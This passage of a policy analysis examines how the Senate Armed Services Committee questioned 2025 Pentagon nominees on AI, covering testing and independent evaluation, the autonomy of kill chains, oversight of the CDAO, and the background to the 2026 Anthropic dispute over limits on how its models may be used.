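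Michael said little at confirmation that bore directly on the dispute. He and Budd discussed supply chains in terms of dependence on China, and the risk Michael described was that a foreign rival would steal American technology. He gave no hint that he might regard an American AI developer as a danger.

The closest Michael came to warning of what happened to Anthropic was in his advance answers, in reply to a question about foreign owners of defense companies. He wrote that he expected all contractors, "regardless of ownership," to work toward the department's goals and objectives. Read broadly, that leaves little room for a supplier that sets its own conditions, but it would be unfair to treat the sentence as a warning because the question was about foreign influence.

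His enthusiasm for commercial AI was more relevant. He told King and Tuberville that the department should benefit from the enormous sums companies were spending. Neither senator asked what the department would do if a company limited how its models could be used. An answer in March 2025 would have given Kelly and Slotkin a position to compare with the department's conduct in 2026.

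## Other nominees in 2025 and 2026

The committee asked about AI more directly when it questioned people who would work under Michael. Four of them sought posts in the research and engineering office in 2025: James Mazol as deputy under secretary, Michael Dodd as assistant secretary for critical technologies, Joseph Jewell as assistant secretary for science and technology, and James Caggy as assistant secretary for mission capabilities, whose office runs prototypes and joint experiments.

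Together they answered 418 advance policy questions. Seven mention AI, three of them only in the title of the CDAO. The other four are about AI research, biotechnology, experiments and testing. Neither the committee nor the nominees mentioned Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force in the four questionnaires.

The nominees answered at different points in the year. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Dodd*, Dodd does not mention the CDAO's move under Emil Michael, so he probably answered before August. The committee's *Advance Policy Questions for James Mazol* and *Advance Policy Questions for Joseph Jewell* use the department's new name but still refer to 14 critical technology areas, so they date from between September and November. Caggy appeared at the same hearing as Jewell, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon, Navy Nominees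 Outline Defense Priorities in Senate Confirmation Hearing*.

The table shows the four questions on AI itself and one the committee asked Pete Hegseth, the nominee for Secretary of Defense. The committee did not mention AI in its questions to Jewell, so his row shows a question about research ethics.

| Nominee | Post | Date of answers | What the committee asked | What the nominee promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
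| Hegseth | Secretary of Defense | January 2025 | Are the tools and training for information operations keeping pace with adversaries, for example in generative AI? | To review current tools and explore faster adoption |
| Dodd | Critical technologies | 2025, probably before August | What is your role in AI research, and how will you support progress? | To drive AI forward through research and development |
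| Mazol | Deputy under secretary | September to November 2025 | How would you increase work with the CDAO on data processing for biotechnology? | Nothing specific; he said the CDAO's move would help |
| Caggy | Mission capabilities | September to November 2025 | How would you use AI in joint experiments? | To learn what exists and evaluate further uses |
| Caggy | Mission capabilities | September to November 2025 | What changes does developmental testing need for autonomous and AI-enabled systems? | Nothing specific; he said work remained |
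| Jewell | Science and technology | September to November 2025 | How should new research programs take account of ethical, legal and societal implications? | Nothing specific; he said programs should consider them |

### Speed and private technology

Dodd and Mazol repeated Michael's main argument. They wrote, in the same words, that in AI and several other fields the pace of innovation outside government is "far faster than within," and that the department had to close the gap. Dodd also repeated Michael's phrase about stopping failed projects "with haste."

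Dodd took a more definite position on AI than most nominees. The committee asked him where the department had to lead and where it could "safely take a fast follower approach," which means letting others go first and copying what works. He ruled out following in two fields, AI and quantum technology, because he thought every other military capability would depend on them.

Dodd's position is hard to reconcile with his claim about private companies. If they innovate far faster than the government, the department is already following them in AI. He may have meant that the United States must stay ahead of other countries, since he wrote of American leadership before the department's. The difference affects how the department should spend its money, because it would need a huge research program of its own to lead the companies but might only need to buy American technology quickly and use it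 well to lead China.

Mazol went further at his hearing, saying he wanted to turn the department into an "AI-first organization," with AI in everything from headquarters systems to tactical equipment, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He said a military "forged in the white heat of the AI revolution" would be very different from today's. He also stressed the need to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. A senator would struggle to check whether a department had become "AI-first," since the term could mean anything from buying chatbots for office staff to redesigning how units fight.

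His written answers were more restrained. When the committee asked which technologies should have the highest priority, he deferred to the under secretary but gave his "personal view" that AI, hypersonics, directed energy and biotechnology were among them. Jewell answered in almost the same sentence, listing the same four technologies in the same order, also as his "personal view."

Jewell, a hypersonics researcher at Purdue University, had less reason to discuss AI because his office would not oversee it. But he repeated the same sentence in four answers, saying he would speed up research in areas like hypersonics, directed energy and AI. Aprille Joy Ericsson, the earlier nominee for the same post, had not included AI among her highest priorities.

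Dodd, Mazol and Jewell all took office, according to the *R&E Leadership* page of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Dodd also became acting deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, where he had once worked. That position gave him a direct role in buying the commercial technology he had praised.

### Competition with China

The committee told Dodd that adversaries were gaining unlawful access to American research, and that this was "particularly true in critical technologies such as artificial intelligence." It asked how he would apply two presidential directives, one on the openness of basic research and one on protecting it from foreign governments. Dodd pointed out that the assistant secretary for science and technology was responsible for research security. The committee also asked Jewell, the nominee for that post, about research security, but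 its questions did not mention AI. He said he would continue to carry out both directives unless the president changed them.

The committee got one firm commitment from Jewell on research security by asking whether he would support regular updates to a list of foreign entities that the government has confirmed as engaging in problematic activity. He answered "Yes." Its AI questions to the four nominees were more open-ended. It asked what they thought, what role they saw for themselves or how they would proceed, and a nominee can answer such questions at length without agreeing to anything.

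Mazol told the hearing that his most important task would be to help the department "catch up to and surpass China" where it had fallen behind, and to widen its lead elsewhere. Hegseth was more confident about AI in particular, writing that China had invested in it but that the American commercial sector's AI was "the most advanced in the world," according to DefenseScoop's *Trump's defense secretary nominee pledges to prioritize AI investments* (2025). Four years earlier, Shyu had implied that the United States had lost its lead.

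Hegseth's confidence may also explain why he didn't mention AI when the Senate Armed Services Committee asked which technological advantages he most feared the United States would lose to China. In *Advance Policy Questions for Peter "Pete" B. Hegseth* (2025), he mentioned hypersonic missiles and a reported new fighter jet.

### Who runs AI

The committee asked Mazol to explain the different "roles, responsibilities, and authorities" of the chief information officer, the CDAO and the chief technology officer. The question was useful because officials with overlapping jobs can each assume that another has checked an AI system. Mazol replied that the chief information officer provides the foundation on which the chief technology officer builds, and that the two must work closely together. He said the CDAO's move under Michael was unifying AI strategy and "streamlining management and oversight,"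 but he did not name any decision that belonged to the CDAO.

Caggy gave almost the same answer when the committee asked how his office was working with the CDAO on incompatible data standards. Both men were seeking jobs under the official who had gained control of the CDAO, so they had a reason to present the move as an improvement. Neither addressed the objection that the move had lowered the CDAO's standing in the department.

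The committee's questions did not fully reflect the change. It asked Mazol to describe his relationship with 15 officials and organizations, including DARPA and the Defense Science Board, but not the CDAO, which was now part of the office he would help run.

Mazol had less excuse for vague answers than the other nominees. He had already performed the under secretary's duties, and before that he had been the committee's Republican policy director, responsible for science and technology. He still wrote that he looked forward to "learning more" about how DARPA manages its programs, although the under secretary supervises DARPA. When the committee asked whether the government workforce had enough technical expertise, he said that attracting and keeping the best people was essential, but did not say whether the department had enough of them.

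### Testing and reliability

Caggy was the right person to ask about testing AI because the department's developmental testing organization would report to him. In its *Advance Policy Questions for James Caggy*, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked what changes developmental testing needed "to address autonomous and artificial intelligence enabled systems." It had not asked Shyu or Michael such a pointed question about AI.

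In a two-sentence answer, Caggy said that thorough testing in realistic conditions was critical and that the department "still has work to do" on testing such systems, repeating a line that Shyu and Michael had both submitted. Mazol also used the line, in reply to a general question about testing.

Shyu had raised the problem without being asked. By the time Caggy answered, the committee was asking directly for changes, but Caggy's sentence proposed none. Over four years, four nominees told the committee that work remained. A senator comparing their answers could reasonably have asked how much of that work the department had done since 2021.

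Caggy gave more detail about experiments. The committee asked how he would stop an organization that runs an experiment from trying to "grade its own homework" and ensure an independent evaluation before any decision to buy. He said that each technology in an experiment produces a "body of evidence," a file of performance data and other results, and that he would seek to strengthen the independent analysis.

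Independent evaluation matters a great deal for AI. If a company and a military office choose the location, weather and vehicle types for a test of software that identifies vehicles from the air, the software may do well because the test resembles the data it learned from. An outside evaluator could pick harder conditions. Caggy did not say who the evaluator would be or whether a poor result could block a purchase. He wrote elsewhere that the department should stop projects that show no value in war, but software can be valuable in most battles and still fail dangerously in a few.

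The easiest of his statements to check was a plan to hold more joint exercises with the services and the regional commands "over the next year" to test prototypes. The committee could count the exercises a year later, although more exercises would not necessarily mean better tests. He said he would judge success by "speed with credibility," meaning how quickly the department could prove that a technology works and then field it widely. He wanted to shorten both steps "without compromising safety or effectiveness."

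Like Michael, Mazol committed to having the department's experiments measure whether commercial technology was ready for the battlefield. The committee also suggested a program to test competing American commercial products, modeled on an existing one for foreign equipment. Mazol said only that he looked forward to considering it. The department could use such a program to give several companies' AI models the same military tasks before choosing one.

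Caggy's answer about the existing foreign program ends with the same promise as Mazol's, to consider "the comparative testing program described in the question." The promise makes sense as a reply to what Mazol was asked, but not in Caggy's case, because Caggy was asked how he would use a program that already existed. Someone evidently copied the text from one set of answers to the other.

The shared drafting also makes small edits easy to see. Dodd wrote that the department must invest in the "quality, reliability, and safety" of its AI. Mazol later used a nearly identical sentence with "assured" in place of "safety." Michael wrote in March of learning to "leverage and safely deploy" AI, while Mazol and Jewell both wrote in the fall of deploying "assured" AI.

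The same substitution appears in two separate sentences, so it was probably deliberate, but it does not necessarily show a lower standard. Engineers use "assurance" for evidence that a system will work as intended, which can be more demanding than a loose promise of safety. But a system can reliably do what its operator intends and still harm people nobody meant to harm, and "safety" covers that danger more clearly. None of the nominees defined either word.

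### Hegseth's promise to use AI himself

Hegseth's answers, dated January 6, 2025, were mostly about wars, alliances and the size of the military. The committee asked him whether the department's tools and training for influencing foreign opinion were keeping up with adversaries, particularly in generative AI. He replied that the department had struggled to use fast-moving commercial technology. He promised a review and said he would explore ways to adopt new tools faster. The committee did not ask whether American forces should use AI to produce propaganda, and he did not discuss it.

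He also proposed using AI to monitor cyberspace, fight international criminal organizations and test weapons, according to DefenseScoop. Using AI to test weapons, as distinct from testing the AI inside them, could speed up the analysis of results, but testers would also have to check the testing system itself for errors.

He made his firmest promises about his own office, committing to bring in modern management tools, including AI and machine learning, and to develop Advana, the CDAO's data platform. He said he would require his principal staff to use these tools to "tee up decisions" for the department's senior leaders. Senators could later ask whether he had issued that requirement and which meetings it covered.

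The promise also raised a question about human judgment beyond autonomous weapons. Software that prepares a decision can influence it by leaving out an option or ranking one first, even when a person makes the final choice. An official who relies on the software's summary may never see what is missing. Hegseth did not say how his staff would check the tools' output.

He planned to leave the daily management of research and engineering to his deputy. The committee held a separate hearing for Stephen Feinberg, the nominee for that post, on February 25, 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of Stephen A. Feinberg*, 2025). Senators could question him there as the CDAO's future supervisor.

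### Limits on use

The committee came closest to asking the four technology nominees about limits when it asked Jewell how the department should build ethical, legal and societal considerations into new research "up front." He replied in one sentence that any new research program should consider them, but did not say how. He mentioned neither the department's AI ethical principles nor any procedure for stopping research that raised serious concerns.

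The committee questioned Caggy more directly about the use of force, asking how he would fit uncrewed systems into "joint kill chains," the steps by which forces find a target, decide to attack it and strike. He answered that experiments would show whether the technology was useful, as Michael did when he replied to Sullivan about autonomous weapons. Dodd had given nearly the same answer when the committee asked him which investment mattered most for autonomous vehicles.

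Neither answer covers which steps in a kill chain a person should perform. Caggy promised to complete the programs that connect sensors and weapons across the services, which he said would allow "accelerated" kill chains. He also saw an "obvious need" to keep developing weapons informed by AI. Faster attacks can save the lives of troops under fire, but they leave an operator less time to notice that the software has picked out the wrong target.

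The committee did not raise AI with Hegseth under "Use of Military Force" or "Nuclear Policy," the two headings where it might have seemed most natural. The questions on military force covered presidential authority, the defense of other nations' forces and foreign command of American troops. Hegseth said that force should generally be a last resort. The nuclear questions covered warheads, delivery systems and the modernization of command and control, but not whether AI should have any part in a decision to launch.

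The committee also did not ask the four technology nominees what the department should do if a company restricted the military use of its AI, the issue at the center of the Anthropic dispute in 2026. Caggy gave the most relevant answer, to a question about commercial technology and security. He said he would work to ensure that the department did not buy systems built around "one kind of software," and he favored modular designs that let engineers replace one component without rebuilding the rest. If the department could easily switch to another AI model, a supplier's conditions would constrain it less, and it would have less reason to treat that supplier as a security risk.
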